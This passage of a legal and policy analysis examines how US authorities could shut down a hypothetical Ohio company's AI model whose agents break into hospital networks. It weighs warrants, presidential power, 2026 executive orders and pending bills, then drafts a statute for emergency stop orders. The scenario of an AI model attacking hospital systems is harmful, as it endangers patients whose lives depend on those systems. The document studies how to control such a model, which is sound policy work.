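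The Coreflood case is a useful precedent for stopping software this way. In April 2011, a federal judge in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the servers controlling Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and send the infected machines a command to stop. The department relied on laws against fraud and illegal interception.

Prosecutors could also seek a warrant to seize machines used to commit a crime. Some users asked the model to attack hospitals, which is a crime no matter who owns the servers. A magistrate judge can approve a warrant by phone, and agents could take the machines offline by morning. The judge might hesitate to shut down a whole business when investigators could copy the evidence instead, but the continuing attacks would be a good reason to seize the machines.

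These routes require that someone has broken the law or is about to. If tests showed that the model could attack hospitals but it had not yet done so, prosecutors would have no crime to charge and an injunction would be much harder to get.

Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI". Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that Trump's June order creates the basic structure of a workable system but fails to make it mandatory. Officials could use their contacts under this voluntary framework to ask the company to stop, but its managers have already refused once.

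**Inherent presidential power.** In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no power to do so. In a concurring opinion that is now the usual guide, Justice Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest with Congress's approval, weakest against its will, and uncertain where Congress has been silent.

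A judge would probably conclude that the president was acting against Congress's will, because Congress deliberately limited IEEPA to foreign property and let the power to requisition property lapse. The government would argue in response that Congress has been silent about dangerous AI and that stopping one model for a few days is far milder than running an industry. An order based only on inherent power would also lack IEEPA's penalties, so if the company refused to obey, the government would have to go to court anyway.

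### What the September order and the pending bills add

The executive order of September 29, 2026 does not close the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that agencies must use the new name for whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. A drafter might have to write "super intelligence" in an emergency order, but the term would give the president no more power over the Ohio company. The White House announced an accord with the industry the same day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

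Some bills would create a power to stop or block models, but none is law yet:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would probably exclude the Ohio company as too small. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that its sponsor, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.
- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws, so its wording could affect what Ohio's attorney general can do.
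- A bill from Senator Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports. A model can break into hospitals without being superintelligent, so the ban itself might not cover this one.

### Terms for a statute

Congress can do what IEEPA does not, because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between the states. A company that sells AI to insurers and whose agents break into hospital networks is almost certainly within that power. A statute could read:

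> (a) The Secretary may order anyone who runs an AI model, or supplies computing power for it, to stop the model if there are reasonable grounds to believe that (1) the model has attacked systems on which people's lives depend, or tests repeated by an independent body show that it is likely to; and (2) no narrower step would prevent serious harm in time.
>
> (b) The order must state the facts. The Secretary must give the company the unclassified evidence within 24 hours.
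>
> (c) The order ends after 14 days unless a federal judge finds that both conditions in (a) are more likely than not true. The judge may then extend it by up to 60 days at a time.
>
> (d) The company may challenge the order immediately, and the court must rule within five days. The order remains in force until the court rules. If the company disobeys, a judge may authorize US marshals to disconnect the machines.
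>
> (e) If a court finds that the Secretary lacked reasonable grounds, the United States must pay the losses that the company and its suppliers can prove, even if the order has already ended.

The trigger depends on what the model has done or is likely to do, so it covers a company with 60 employees as well as one with 2,000. The clause on tests covers a model that has not yet attacked anyone, the situation in which warrants and injunctions are weakest. An independent body must repeat those tests because the company and the government may disagree about the results, as Anthropic and the Commerce Department did in June.

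The standard of evidence rises with time. On the first night officials may have only a few server logs, and requiring more could leave the model running. Two weeks later they should have enough evidence to persuade a judge.

A short time limit matters because emergency powers tend to last. The Defense Production Act bill from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would limit control of a material's distribution to one year, plus 180 days if the president reports to Congress that the extension is essential. That limit may suit a shortage of medical masks, but 18 months without its only product would bankrupt the Ohio company. Under the specimen, the government must return to a judge to keep the model off.

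The power to send marshals is included because the Ohio company has no cloud provider that could switch the model off. The marshals would need to visit only one building.

Compensation is the most debatable part. The Constitution probably does not require it when the government stops something dangerous. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia order the destruction of cedar trees that spread disease to apple orchards, without paying for the value of the trees. A company whose model is attacking hospitals has a similarly weak claim. The specimen therefore provides compensation only for orders that lacked reasonable grounds. The company can claim money even after an order ends, so officials could not avoid a ruling by withdrawing the order.

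If the Ohio company earns $50 million a year, the government would owe at most about $1.9 million for sales lost to a mistaken 14-day order. In Case B, where sales are $20 million a day, it would owe $280 million. An official facing a bill that large might hesitate too long in a real emergency, so the court should judge the order by what the Secretary knew when signing it.
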